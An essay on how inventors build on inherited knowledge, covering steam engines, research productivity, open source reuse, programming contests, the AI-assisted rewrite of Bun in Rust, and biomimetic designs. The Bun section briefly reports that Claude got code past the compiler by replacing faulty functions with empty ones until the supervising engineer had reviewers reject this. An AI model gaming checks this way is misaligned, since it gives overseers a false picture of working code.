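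Watt's patent of 1769, which Parliament extended to 1800, covered any engine with a separate condenser and any that used steam instead of air to push the piston. Boulton and Watt charged mines a third of the money they saved on fuel. They also obstructed Jonathan Hornblower, who had patented a rival engine with two cylinders in 1781. Nuvolari concludes that the patent badly slowed innovation, which would mean that Watt, who had added most to the stock of knowledge, also kept other engineers from improving the engine further.

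Progress didn't resume as soon as the patent expired, because Cornish mine owners were content to stop paying Boulton and Watt and neglected their engines for about a decade. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly report on the design, operation and duty of each engine. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a new type of high-pressure engine in Cornwall and let others copy it.

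The economist Robert Allen calls this arrangement collective invention, in which rival firms share technical results and build on one another's changes. Sharing suited the Cornish mines because investors usually held stakes in several of them and so gained from better engines across the district. Engineers, who worked from job to job, could advertise their skill with a high published duty. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari found that Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% afterwards, just when its engines were improving fastest.

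Much of the gain came from admitting steam for only part of the stroke and letting it push the piston the rest of the way as it expanded, so each stroke used less steam. Higher pressure allows more expansion. Pole lists this method among Watt's inventions, but the Cornish engineers took it much further. They also enlarged the boilers, improved the pumps and prevented heat losses. Pole found it hard to say "when, how, or by whom" each improvement had been made. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky, holds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements like these.

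Contemporary theory gave the engineers little help. Most scientists thought heat was a fluid that an engine could not use up, and in 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated from this theory that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. He concluded that the Cornish figures must be exaggerated, but the best engines had passed his limit years before. Like the students with the rolling wheel, the engineers improved a machine they couldn't fully explain, but they knew which features they had changed and could compare the results across dozens of engines.

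Nuvolari credits the shared reports with the rapid rise in duty between 1811 and about 1846, after which the gains slowed. The timing fits, but Trevithick's new design appeared at almost the same time as the reports, so it's hard to separate their effects. Publication alone also wasn't enough to spread a design elsewhere, because people still needed a reason to use it. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009) write in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* that engineers widely discussed the Cornish engine's fuel savings, yet Lancashire kept using Watt's low-pressure type.

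### Would someone else have done it?

Watt felt that other people were close behind him. James Pickard beat him to a patent on using a crank to turn an engine's up-and-down motion into rotation, so Watt had to devise a gear that did the same job. In 1782 he complained to Boulton that nature seemed to put the same things into several heads at once.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) generalized this argument. They listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time, and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. The writer Kevin Kelly quotes two of their examples on his blog, The Technium: four people in four countries discovered sunspots in 1611, and four formulated the conservation of energy in 1847. The sunspot discoveries illustrate the role of preconditions, because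 the telescope had reached astronomers only a couple of years earlier.

The sociologist Robert Merton developed the argument in 1961. He proposed that independent duplication is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries made by one scientist would have been made by several if the others hadn't stopped work when they saw the first one published. In his view, other scientists could have made each of a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many of them to make them all. By Merton's count, Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, so replacing him would have required a large number of other scientists.

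Critics object that lists of this kind use loose criteria. The economist Jacob Schmookler pointed out that they often give one name to different inventions. For example, Watt, Hornblower and William Symington all patented economical pumping engines between 1769 and 1787, but their engines worked differently. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, Hornblower expanded it through two cylinders in turn, and Symington condensed it in the bottom of the main cylinder, below a second, floating piston. A careless list might count these as one invention with three inventors. Similarly, the historian Thomas Kuhn argued in 1959 that the supposed co-discoverers of the conservation of energy had mostly said different things, which looked the same only afterwards.

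Even genuine duplicates don't prove that an invention was inevitable. *Progression of the Inevitable*, also by Kelly, cites a count of 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, but concedes that proving inevitability would require rerunning history. A list of duplicates also can't show how many inventions had only one inventor.

How much Watt contributed to designers' speed depends on how long someone else would have taken to invent his condenser. It came more than fifty years after Newcomen's engine, and many engineers worked on the problem in that time, so perhaps Watt saved decades. But Cullen published his work on boiling in a vacuum only in 1756, nine years before Watt's invention. If that was the last thing an inventor needed, someone else might soon have followed. Hornblower's and Symington's work can't settle this, because it came after Watt had patented his condenser. Even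 if others could have invented the condenser, they would have needed insight to solve the same problem.

### The cost of learning and extending a large stock

An ironmonger and a plumber could build the best engine of 1712, but most modern inventors need years of specialised training. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. The more earlier people have discovered, the longer a newcomer must study before adding anything. As Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) note in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, his 2009 study found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and that research teams were growing. (The Jones among the paper's authors is a different economist, Charles Jones.)

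Bloom and colleagues measured how much research it takes to keep technology improving at a steady rate. They divided the growth rate of a technology, or of the whole economy's productivity, by the effective number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the United States economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth slowed somewhat, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. By one of two measures, though, cotton research became more productive, and some cancer research did so until the mid-1980s.

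For a given amount of improvement, progress got harder more slowly in chips than in the economy as a whole. Chip density grew about 35% a year while research productivity fell about 7%, so each 1% gain in density made the next gain roughly 0.2% harder, compared with more than 3% for the whole economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because the industry kept hiring more researchers and advanced so far.

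These results are about percentages, and Bloom and colleagues say a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about 21 times, so the last doubling added roughly a million times as many transistors to a chip as the first. There were 18 times as many researchers by then, but each still added more than 50,000 times as many transistors as a researcher in the early 1970s. The steam engine followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Watt's first doubling added about 9 million to the duty, and the Cornish doubling after 1821 added more than 50 million. As the stock grows, one person's contribution can shrink as a percentage and still grow in absolute terms, because there is more to improve.

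Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds considerable agreement that constant research effort hasn't produced constant growth. The dispute is mostly about why. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, argue that ideas are still coming. According to Coughter's summary, the study links American business records from 1977 to 2021 with patents and research spending. Patents per unit of research rose, and patenting remained about as closely tied to a firm's productivity growth as before. The decline was in growth that patents didn't account for. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may just be harder to sell.

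This seriously challenges the earlier paper's title, but its figures less so. Patents vary in how much knowledge they contain, so researchers could each be producing more patents while making smaller advances. The steady link between patents and productivity makes it less likely that patents have simply become trivial. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 105 studies of science, patents, products and music, which report fairly consistently that new work displaces earlier work less than it used to. That could mean existing knowledge has become harder to overturn, or just that people now build on it more.

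Inventors may also be working on less similar problems than they used to. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes roughly 40% of the long-run fall in American research productivity to this change, which makes inventors' results more valuable but harder for others to absorb. The burden of knowledge and the exhaustion of easy ideas also contribute. The paper's patent data, which begin in 1836, also show a 98% fall in the rate of interferences, the legal disputes in which separate inventors claim the same invention. Part of that fall may be due to changes in patent law, since in 2013 the United States stopped awarding patents to the first person to invent. But if most of it reflects a real decline in simultaneous invention, a modern inventor may be harder to replace than Ogburn and Thomas's examples suggest.

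## What a programmer inherits before writing a line

Programmers escape part of the burden of knowledge because they can use earlier work without learning how it was done. A programmer can alphabetize a list of names with one short instruction, which runs sorting code that someone else wrote long ago. The programmer in Yudkowsky's essay, who designs a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, could therefore be relying on thousands of people whose work they have never read.

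### The layers underneath

Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon writing a program that takes orders for a bakery's website. The program runs on a processor, whose circuits carry out simple instructions such as adding two numbers. An operating system, such as Linux, shares the processor and memory among programs and manages the disk and the network, so the programmer can save an order without knowing what kind of disk the computer has. A compiler translates the program from a language people can read into the processor's instructions and catches many mistakes. Libraries of ready-made code encrypt the customers' card numbers and draw the sales charts.

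Programmers inherit methods and explanations as well as code. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for doing something, such as finding the shortest delivery route. A programmer who writes new code for a known algorithm still inherits the method. Documentation explains how to use existing code and methods, and programmers also look up answers that other people have posted online.

Unlike the knowledge a pencil maker inherits, much of what a programmer inherits is code that performs tasks when run. In Henrich's model of Tasmania, most learners end up less skilled than the person they copy, whereas a copied file is identical to the original, although people still have to learn how to use it.

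### How much of the code is somebody else's

Synopsys' *2024 OSSRA report* (2024) found that 77% of the code and files in 1,067 commercial codebases audited during 2023 came from open source projects, whose code other people may reuse. A later edition, Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), found open source code in 98% of 947 codebases, with an average of 1,180 open source components per application, up from 911 a year earlier. Both companies sell tools for managing such code, and some of the audits took place because one firm was buying another, so the samples may not be typical.

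The inherited share is also large in academic counts. Soto-Valero, Tiwari and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Specialization of Third-Party Java Dependencies*, counted classes, the units into which Java code is divided, in 30 well-known projects. The projects' developers wrote 15,594 classes, and the libraries they used contained 135,343, or 8.7 times as many. But projects often need only a little of a library. The project jacop, for example, included a library of 2,984 classes and could reach only two of them. After the researchers removed the classes their tool flagged as unnecessary, the ratio fell to 5 to 1, so about one class in six was the developers' own.

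Massacci and Pashchenko (2021), in *Technical Leverage in a Software Ecosystem*, measured lines of code in 8,464 versions of popular Java libraries. In a typical library with up to 100,000 lines of its own code, that code made up only about 6% of the total, and the rest was borrowed. Larger libraries were mostly their own developers' work. Borrowing seemed to delay releases only slightly. Massacci and Pashchenko estimated that the time between releases was about 17% longer for a small or medium library with sixteen times as much borrowed code as its own than for one with equal amounts. However, their statistical model explained less than 4% of the variation in release intervals. The time between releases also differs from the time needed to design something new, which can take years even in a project that publishes a version every month.

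These counts leave out the hardware, the operating system and the compiler. Some of the code counted as new can also be inherited, since *Beyond Dependencies* (2024) reports that programmers commonly copy files from one open source project into another. On the other hand, lines of code are a poor measure of design effort. Two new lines that connect the bakery's orders to its oven schedule might contain the whole idea of the program.

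If the hundred-part machine had the same proportions as the typical smaller library or the trimmed Java projects, its programmer would have written between 6 and 17 of the parts. The earlier assumption of five new parts is just below this range.

### Contests in which everyone could copy

Counting inherited code doesn't measure how much each person improved it. In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) could trace improvements line by line. They studied 19 week-long contests run between 1998 and 2012 by MathWorks, the maker of the MATLAB programming language. The contests averaged about 120 participants each and produced 47,967 entries in total.

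The problems resembled finding the shortest route through many cities. Nobody could expect to find a perfect answer in a week, so there was always room for improvement. The score depended mainly on how good an entry's answers were and how fast it ran, with a smaller penalty for complicated code. Once the organisers' system had scored an entry, anyone could see the code and copy it. The later contests hid entries for the first two days, and the study excluded those days.

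To measure copying, Miu and colleagues compared each entry with the leading entry at the time. If line *j* appears *x*ⱼ times in one entry and *y*ⱼ times in the other, then

similarity = 2 Σ min(*x*ⱼ, *y*ⱼ) / Σ (*x*ⱼ + *y*ⱼ).

The score is 0 for entries with no lines in common and 1 for entries with exactly the same lines. Two entries of 100 lines that share 90 of them score 0.9. Lines had to match character for character, apart from spaces and capitalization.

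Half of all entries scored above 0.9, and only 3.8% had at least as many new lines as old ones. By the end of a contest, the best score was on average 40 times better than the first, though only about 6% of entries beat the leader.

Miu and colleagues call small changes to the leading entry "tweaks" and large departures from it "leaps". Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, but by 16 to 1 among those that took the lead. A tweak was therefore about five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But the leaps that did so improved the score more, by an average of 0.0033 compared with 0.0003 for tweaks, on a scale that made the contests comparable.

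For every 0.0048 gained from sixteen average tweaks, leaps added another 0.0033. Leaps made up only 6% of the entries that took the lead, but by this estimate they produced about 40% of the total gain. The estimate is rough because individual gains varied widely around these averages. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the reply from culture, in which individuals add almost nothing.

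The people who made leaps relied on others too. On average, a successful leap contained lines that first appeared in 36 earlier entries, and a successful tweak contained lines from 64. Each person usually copied from only two or three recent entries, but those already combined code from many others. As a result, the average successful entry included work by 19 people.

Comparing matching lines doesn't measure how much thought went into a change. A programmer may alter a single line after understanding the problem better than anyone before, and a copied program can look new just because someone renamed all its variables. The contests also had a fixed task and an immediate score, which made it unusually easy to see what was worth copying. They are good evidence about what Derex calls Type I improvement, in which people optimize an existing kind of design, but nobody could win by inventing a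 program that did something else.

Copying also made entries more alike as a contest went on, and Miu and colleagues warn that people may neglect a promising new approach if it doesn't take the lead at once.

### Who took the lead

A minority of the contestants made all the advances. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, looked at 1,964 participants and found that only 22% ever took the lead. Contestants whose entries were always very different from the leading one hardly ever took the lead, and those who submitted only close copies of it rarely did. The most successful contestants alternated between refining the leading program and trying something quite different.

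Persistence may explain part of this. Contestants who took the lead submitted ten times as many entries as the others, on average. Anyone who enters that often has more chances to win and probably tries a wider range of approaches, and the team's main model didn't adjust for the number of entries. But 8% of those who took the lead had submitted only one entry, so persistence wasn't essential.

People also paid attention to reputation. Contestants who had led a different contest had more influence on later entries than their current scores could account for. Relying on reputation can help people find good code among many entries, but it can also stop an unknown contestant's good idea from spreading.

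### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

The contestants inherited parts of a solution, but in a project from May 2026 the whole design existed beforehand. Bun runs JavaScript programs and includes tools for building and testing them. Jarred Sumner started it in 2021 by translating part of an existing tool, esbuild, line by line from the programming language Go into another, Zig. By 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating all of it into a third language, Rust, in 11 days by supervising copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude.

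Bun moved from Zig to Rust because mistakes in releasing memory were making it crash or use more and more memory. In Zig, programmers have to write the instructions that release memory when the program has finished with it. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

The old program supplied nearly all of the design. Each of its 1,448 Zig files was a working model for a new one, and Sumner deliberately kept the structure the same. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could run on the new version without changes. On Linux they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Claude could use them to find out whether a repair worked, without anyone having to decide again what Bun ought to do.

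The translation still took work. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how common patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude then worked out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory, which Rust requires programmers to make clear. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others reviewing it for faults. They had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. Sumner mostly watched for problems and changed the instructions. When Claude was getting code past the compiler by replacing faulty functions with empty ones, for example, he told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds.

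The new version fixed 128 bugs. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. Bun also ran 2% to 5% faster on Sumner's benchmarks. The translation introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, mostly where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one line in the Zig version both checked a result and performed a necessary step. Rust leaves that kind of check out of finished programs, so the step disappeared too. Translating that line correctly required understanding what it did, not just copying its form.

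Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the project looking successful. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the Rust version of Bun inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the translation was good enough for everyday use.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same job by hand. If so, Claude cut the engineers' time to roughly a hundredth, and using it cost about $165,000. The engineer and the old program were the same in either case, so the saving came from Claude, which had learned from a large body of human writing.

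Bun's design had already taken five years, on top of the work that went into esbuild, so the 11 days were not its design time. Copying a finished design can be fast in nature too, since some bacteria duplicate all their DNA in under an hour.

### Putting the parts together

Bun's first version is a better test of the afternoon example. Sumner wrote it in a year, without help from language models, and credits Zig with making that possible. Besides the code translated from esbuild, today's Bun contains the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser, an encryption library from Google and the SQLite database. Different groups made these for their own purposes, and somebody had to see that they would be useful together and write the code that connects them.

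A year is much longer than an afternoon but still extremely short compared with the millions of years Yudkowsky allows natural selection for a complex design. Finishing a machine in an afternoon is plausible only if most of its parts already exist and fit together easily.

Finding parts that belong together can be a large problem. Black Duck keeps records of more than ten million open source projects, which could form about 50 trillion pairs, nearly all of them pointless. Programmers can ignore almost all of these pairs because they know what the program is for. Earlier choices also help them. Of the 11 libraries in jacop, its developers selected six, and those six brought in the other five as dependencies.

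Natural selection has much less freedom than a programmer to combine parts. Animals inherit nearly all their genes from parents of the same or a closely related species, so a useful feature of a squid's eye can't simply pass to a mammal. Bacteria, however, pick up genes from distant relatives, and the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. Even in these cases, selection acts only after the transfer, by favouring or removing the result. A programmer can choose a part for what it does, take it from a project with an entirely separate history, and write an adapter if it doesn't fit.

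## Fasteners, adhesives and surfaces copied from organisms

An engineer who borrows from a plant or animal usually has to work out what the part does, how it does it, and how to make something similar from other materials, whereas a programmer who borrows code gets a part that already works. Even so, natural selection may already have done much of the search for a working design, in which case it has added to the engineer's stock of knowledge.

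How much accumulated cultural knowledge has added depends on what the engineer takes from the organism. An engineer can copy a design by reproducing the shape and arrangement of its parts, or copy a principle by using the same effect in another form. Sometimes an organism shows only that something is possible. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but nobody could learn from a bird how to build a propeller.

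### Burrs and hook-and-loop fasteners

In 1941 the Swiss engineer George de Mestral came back from a hunting trip with burdock burrs stuck to his trousers and his dog. Under a microscope he saw that the burrs had tiny hooks, which had caught in the loops of the fabric and in the fur. Dressmakers had used hooks and eyes for centuries, but each hook had to line up with its eye. A burr has so many hooks that some catch wherever it lands.

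Plants have evolved such hooks more than once. According to *Biomimetics in Botanical Gardens*, burdock hooks are modified bracts, the small leaves around a flower head, while the hooks on other burrs developed from flower parts or from spines on the fruit. The principle evidently works in many forms, so an engineer had some freedom in how to build it.

De Mestral still had to work out how to manufacture the hooks, which needed to be firm enough to hold and flexible enough to let go. Velcro, the company he founded, says he visited textile plants across Europe and met much scepticism before he found help in Lyon. Swissinfo's *How a Swiss invention hooked the world* credits a weaver there and a loom-maker in Basel, and says he discovered by trial and error that nylon formed tough hooks when sewn under infrared light. Each hook started as a woven loop, which a machine had to cut at a precise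 angle. He eventually did this with a cutter based on barbers' clippers.

De Mestral applied for a Swiss patent in 1951 and received it in 1954, but mass production didn't begin until nearly twenty years after the hunting trip. *Biomimetics in Botanical Gardens* gives the development time as eight years, presumably counting only the time to a working fastener. He got the principle from the burr almost at once. Nylon, looms and clippers came from accumulated human knowledge, and he spent most of the two decades making them work together.

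The modern fastener is strong but wears out. Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Bioinspired Superdurable Pestle‐Loop Mechanical Interlocker*, measured a commercial tape that resisted a sideways pull of 10.8 newtons per square centimetre, roughly the weight of one kilogram on each square centimetre. After 1,000 openings, the force needed to peel it apart had fallen to 43% of its original value, and after about 4,000 it hardly held.

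For comparison, Wilson, Redcliffe and colleagues (2025), in *Why catch when you can throw?*, dragged a single burdock burr across animal pelts. Moving it took 4.4 newtons on red deer fur and 7.2 on fake fur. The burr was about 35 millimetres across, so the hook-and-loop tape probably holds several times as much for its area. But the tape's loops are made to fit its hooks, whereas a burr has to catch whatever fur comes past and only needs to work once.

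Wilson and colleagues wanted to attach tracking tags to wild animals without capturing them, so they tested real burrs and 3D-printed copies. On deer fur, the real burr held about 30 to 130 times as well as three printed versions. More than eighty years after de Mestral's walk, picking a good burr was still easier than printing one, so they used real burrs in their field trials in Greece, where one feral dog was still carrying its tag about 12 hours later.

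Jiao and colleagues improved the fastener by copying a second organism, the dragonfly, which steadies its head with club-shaped hairs that lock together and release. They passed ordinary hook tape just above the flame of an alcohol lamp, melting each hook into a ball on a stem. The new tape held twice as well against a sideways pull and kept its grip through 30,000 openings. They applied the dragonfly's principle to a product that people had already been improving for decades.

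### Gecko feet and dry adhesives

People have watched geckos run up walls since antiquity without being able to copy their grip. A gecko's toes are densely covered in microscopic hairs that split into even finer tips. The tips get so close to a surface that the weak attraction between molecules adds up to a strong grip, with no glue. This became clear only around 2000, when Kellar Autumn and other biologists measured the force of a single hair. Until then, the gecko mainly showed that such a grip was possible.

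Engineers then had to find materials and shapes that they could manufacture at that size. Many of their adhesives have pillars with mushroom-shaped tips, whereas a gecko's hairs have flat, angled tips. Stark, Klittich and colleagues (2016) tested one of these adhesives at two temperatures and four levels of humidity in *The effect of temperature and humidity on adhesion of a gecko-inspired adhesive*. With one exception, its resistance to a sideways pull matched that of living geckos. *Reversible Adhesive Bio-Toe with Hierarchical Structure Inspired by Gecko* reports that the best dry adhesives can equal or surpass the gecko. It describes their use in wall-climbing robots, grippers for fragile parts and spacecraft that catch loose objects.

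Sixteen years is a short time to get from measuring one gecko hair to making a matching adhesive, if we don't count the centuries people spent watching geckos. But besides holding on, a gecko lets go within milliseconds, as *Gecko-Inspired Controllable Adhesive* points out, and a simple pulling test doesn't measure that.

Geckos can't stick to everything. In *Influence of substrate modulus on gecko adhesion*, live geckos held about 17 newtons on a stiff plastic, enough to hold up a 1.7-kilogram weight, but on soft silicone they couldn't support their own weight.

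The principle is also harder to use on a larger scale, for example to let a person climb a window. *A Review of the State of Dry Adhesives* explains that small animals have more surface for their mass. An animal ten times as long as a gecko and the same shape would have 100 times the toe pad area but 1,000 times the weight, so each square centimetre of pad would have to carry ten times the load.

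### Shark skin and riblets

Sharks are covered in tiny scales called denticles. In fast species, these scales have fine ridges running from head to tail. Engineers have copied the ridges as riblets, narrow parallel grooves that reduce friction with water or air.

Water in contact with a moving surface moves along with it, so there is a thin layer next to the surface in which the speed changes quickly. In turbulent flow, small whirls in this layer carry fast water towards the surface, which increases the drag. Riblets hinder the sideways motion of the whirls, but only if the spacing is right. *Multi-fidelity modelling of shark skin denticle flows* gives the measure that matters as

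*s*⁺ = *s* *u* / *ν*,

where *s* is the distance between ridges, *ν* is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density, and *u* is a speed calculated from the friction at the surface. While *s*⁺ is small, the benefit grows in proportion to it. When the ridges are too far apart, they reach into the turbulent water and become ordinary roughness.

Palmer and Young (2015), in *Surface drag reduction and flow separation control in pelagic vertebrates*, calculate that the best spacing for a one-metre animal swimming at 4 metres per second is 0.10 millimetres. For a ten-metre animal, it is 0.12 millimetres at the same speed and 0.04 millimetres at 15 metres per second. Engineers therefore have to recalculate the spacing for each size and speed rather than copy it from a shark to a ship.

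Carefully designed riblets cut friction by up to 10% in the laboratory. The best have thin, sharp walls that are too delicate to use, and sturdier shapes cut friction by 6% or 7%. Palmer and Young put the achievable reduction in practice at 3% to 5%. A few results are much higher. *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Surface and Morphological Structures* (2026) describes an experiment by Osman and colleagues in which one design reduced drag by about 30%, while several others with the same ridges at different spacings increased it. The experiment is good evidence that spacing matters, but weaker evidence of how much riblets usually reduce drag.

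Plain thin blades copied from shark skin seem to reduce friction better than the skin itself. Dietrich Bechert and his co-workers built model shark scales about 100 times life size and tested them in a tank of oil, which is thick enough to flow around a large model as water flows around a small one. Palmer and Young report that even a detailed replica of the skin had no striking effect on friction, and that plain thin blades did significantly better. Later tests with real shark skin found less friction, so the question isn't settled.

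The scales' main function may be to keep water flowing smoothly along the shark's body. Flexible scales can bristle where water starts to flow backwards along the flank, and this keeps the flow attached. It reduces a different kind of drag and probably helps the shark turn. If this is their main function, the drag reduction that engineers copied may be of little use to sharks.

The idea also misled some biologists, who suggested that the keeled scales of mosasaurs, extinct marine lizards, reduced friction as riblets do. Palmer and Young showed that the scales were at least two millimetres across, over ten times too large to work as riblets, and probably increased friction.

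Bechert presented work on the drag of shark skin in 1985. Thirty years later, Palmer and Young cited promising tests for aircraft and ships. *Hierarchical Riblet Structures for Enhanced Drag Reduction* (2025) proposes a new pattern for water pipes, but still describes the performance of earlier riblets in large-scale use as modest. Shark skin was a less certain guide for designers than the burr, and copying it brought a smaller benefit.

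### Why organisms are hard to copy

An organism comes without a specification. De Mestral could see the hooks, but he couldn't see how stiff they had to be or which features he could leave out. Nor could he use the plant's method of production, since a burdock grows its hooks and a loom has to weave them. (Engineers who use enzymes or whole cells can take over some of the production as well.)

Most parts of an organism also serve several functions, so their form is a compromise. Vincent (2023), in *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs*, argues more generally that no organism can be the best at every task. These compromises make it hard to tell which features matter for the one function an engineer wants. They also explain how a copy can outperform the original, since a sheet of riblets, for example, doesn't have to bend, grow or keep off parasites.

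Vincent's own example is a probe for brain surgery based on the egg-laying tube of a wasp. The wasp drills into wood with this tube, which is about one millimetre thick and would buckle if the wasp just pushed it. The tube has three parts that slide along one another and have backward-pointing teeth. Two parts grip the sides of the hole while the wasp pushes the third forward, and then the parts change roles. A team at Imperial College London used this principle to make the probe, which a surgeon can steer around blood vessels.

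The wasp's tube is very stiff, whereas the probe had to be soft enough to bend without damaging the brain. Vincent admits he and a colleague hadn't realised that the stiffness should match the material being drilled. They might have seen this if they had compared their wasp with related species that drill into soft plants. Because the plastic was soft, the engineers had to work out for themselves how to keep the sliding parts together. They also replaced the wasp's sense organs with X-ray maps of the brain.

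### Comparing how biology and engineering solve problems

BioTRIZ is an ambitious attempt to compare human design with design by natural selection. It adapts TRIZ, a system that the Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller derived from patents. TRIZ describes a problem as a conflict between two requirements, such as stiffness and flexibility in the same structure. The science writer Philip Ball explains in Chemistry World that one solution to this conflict is to hinge stiff pieces together, as in a suit of armour. A table with 39 rows and 39 columns lists which of 40 general principles have solved each kind of conflict.

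Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues made a similar table for biology in *Biomimetics* (2006). Two of them, Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva, report in *TRIZ Evolution Trends in Biological and Technological Design Strategies* (2009) that they analysed 500 biological phenomena, from cells to ecosystems, and about 2,500 conflicts. They reduced the 39 features to six (substance, structure, energy, information, space and time), then filled in one six-by-six table for technology and another for biology.

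The two tables had a similarity of only 0.12, where 1 would mean identical. Engineers mostly solved problems by changing how they used energy, for instance by welding or heating, whereas organisms relied more on structure and information. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* gives energy's share as 60% in technology and 5% in biology. A burr fits this pattern because it holds by its shape alone.

The similarity between biology and technology is low, but it is still about twice what chance would produce. Combining the principles listed for each conflict in the two published tables gives 301 entries, of which 33, or 11%, appear in both. This is close to the published figure. Filling both tables at random from the 40 principles would have produced only about 19 matches, or 6%. Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva also found all 40 principles in organisms, so the difference lies in where each principle is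 used.

Vincent has since pointed out weaknesses in the original TRIZ table. He knows of no record of which patents went into it, and no statistical test of whether its principles overlap or cover all of engineering. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV*, applied a version of the method to a floor scrubber, but they note a common complaint that it depends too much on the designer's experience. Classifying thousands of biological conflicts must have required similar judgement, so the percentages are rough.

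### How much engineering draws on organisms

Research that claims to draw on organisms is growing quickly, but often includes little detail about them. Zhang, Baeckens and colleagues (2025), in *Overlooked sources of inspiration in biomimetic research*, used the language model GPT-4o to read the titles, keywords and abstracts of 74,359 publications. Only 38% named an identifiable organism. Of the organisms named, 22.6% were particular species, and nearly half were groups as broad as insects or molluscs. More than a third of the species-level cases were humans.

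These figures suggest, but don't prove, that much of the field works by loose analogy. Many of the papers that named no organism were about theory or methods, and the word "gecko" may appear in an abstract when the paper gives the species. It is more telling that fewer than 9% of the papers that named an organism used more than one. As Vincent learned from the wasp, comparing related species is a good way to find out which features matter.

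The share is even smaller among patents. *Biomimicry Industry and Patent Trends* reports a keyword search that found 4,994 candidates in the United States, before irrelevant ones such as fishing lures shaped like animals were removed. The United States grants more than 300,000 patents a year, so all the candidates together equal less than 2% of one year's total. The search will have missed inventors who borrowed from an organism without mentioning it, but there would have to be a great many of them to raise the share much.

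### Information that selection paid for

On one view, bioinspired engineers use information that natural selection accumulated over millions of years through the failure of countless organisms. The burr is a good example. De Mestral knew from the start that small hooks could hold firmly and still come loose, so he only had to work out how to make them. That probably helped him persist through years of rejection. The gecko likewise gave engineers a reason to look for an adhesive that works without glue, and its hairs gave them a place to start.

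But a working example narrows the search only as far as people understand it. People could observe geckos for more than two thousand years before anyone had the microscopes and theories to learn much from their feet. With shark skin, engineers got most of the useful knowledge from their own experiments, and the idea they took from sharks would have been just as useful if it had been wrong about sharks. We also don't know how long people would have taken to invent any of these things without the organism.

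People can also easily mistake resemblance for borrowing. Ball gives the example of Russian spacecraft with wooden heat shields that burned away on re-entry. The shields resemble the sacrificial layers of some organisms, but that alone doesn't show that the designers got the idea from nature, because design and natural selection can independently produce the same way of surviving damage.

Some of the most important inventions had no obvious model in nature. Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva observe that machines mostly use rotation, while organisms mostly move back and forth. Some bacteria swim by spinning a filament, but biologists established this only in the 1970s, thousands of years after people began using wheels. Newcomen's engine didn't imitate an animal either. The transistor came from research on how electrons behave in semiconductors. Nerve cells also switch electrical signals, but they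 do it by letting charged atoms through a membrane.

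## Engineering with evolved proteins and genomes

De Mestral saw how a burr held on, then spent years working out how to make nylon do the same. Biotechnologists can often skip that stage by taking an evolved molecule, or its genetic sequence, and having living cells manufacture it. Natural selection has already produced a working part, which they can reuse as a programmer reuses an open source library. Someone still has to find a use for the part, and that use may be very different from its function in the organism.

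### Two borrowed tools

The polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. Heating the DNA to about 95°C separates its two strands. As the mixture cools, short pieces of DNA called primers attach at either end of the chosen stretch, and an enzyme called DNA polymerase extends each primer into a full copy. Each cycle roughly doubles the number of copies, so thirty cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion.

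Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian company Cetus, thought of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) in 1983. He and his colleagues first used a polymerase from a gut bacterium, but the heating in each cycle destroyed it, so someone had to add more every time. By 1988 the Cetus team had switched to Taq polymerase, which survives the heating and comes from a bacterium that biologists had found in a Yellowstone hot spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) cites Taq polymerase as a natural oddity that transformed medicine.

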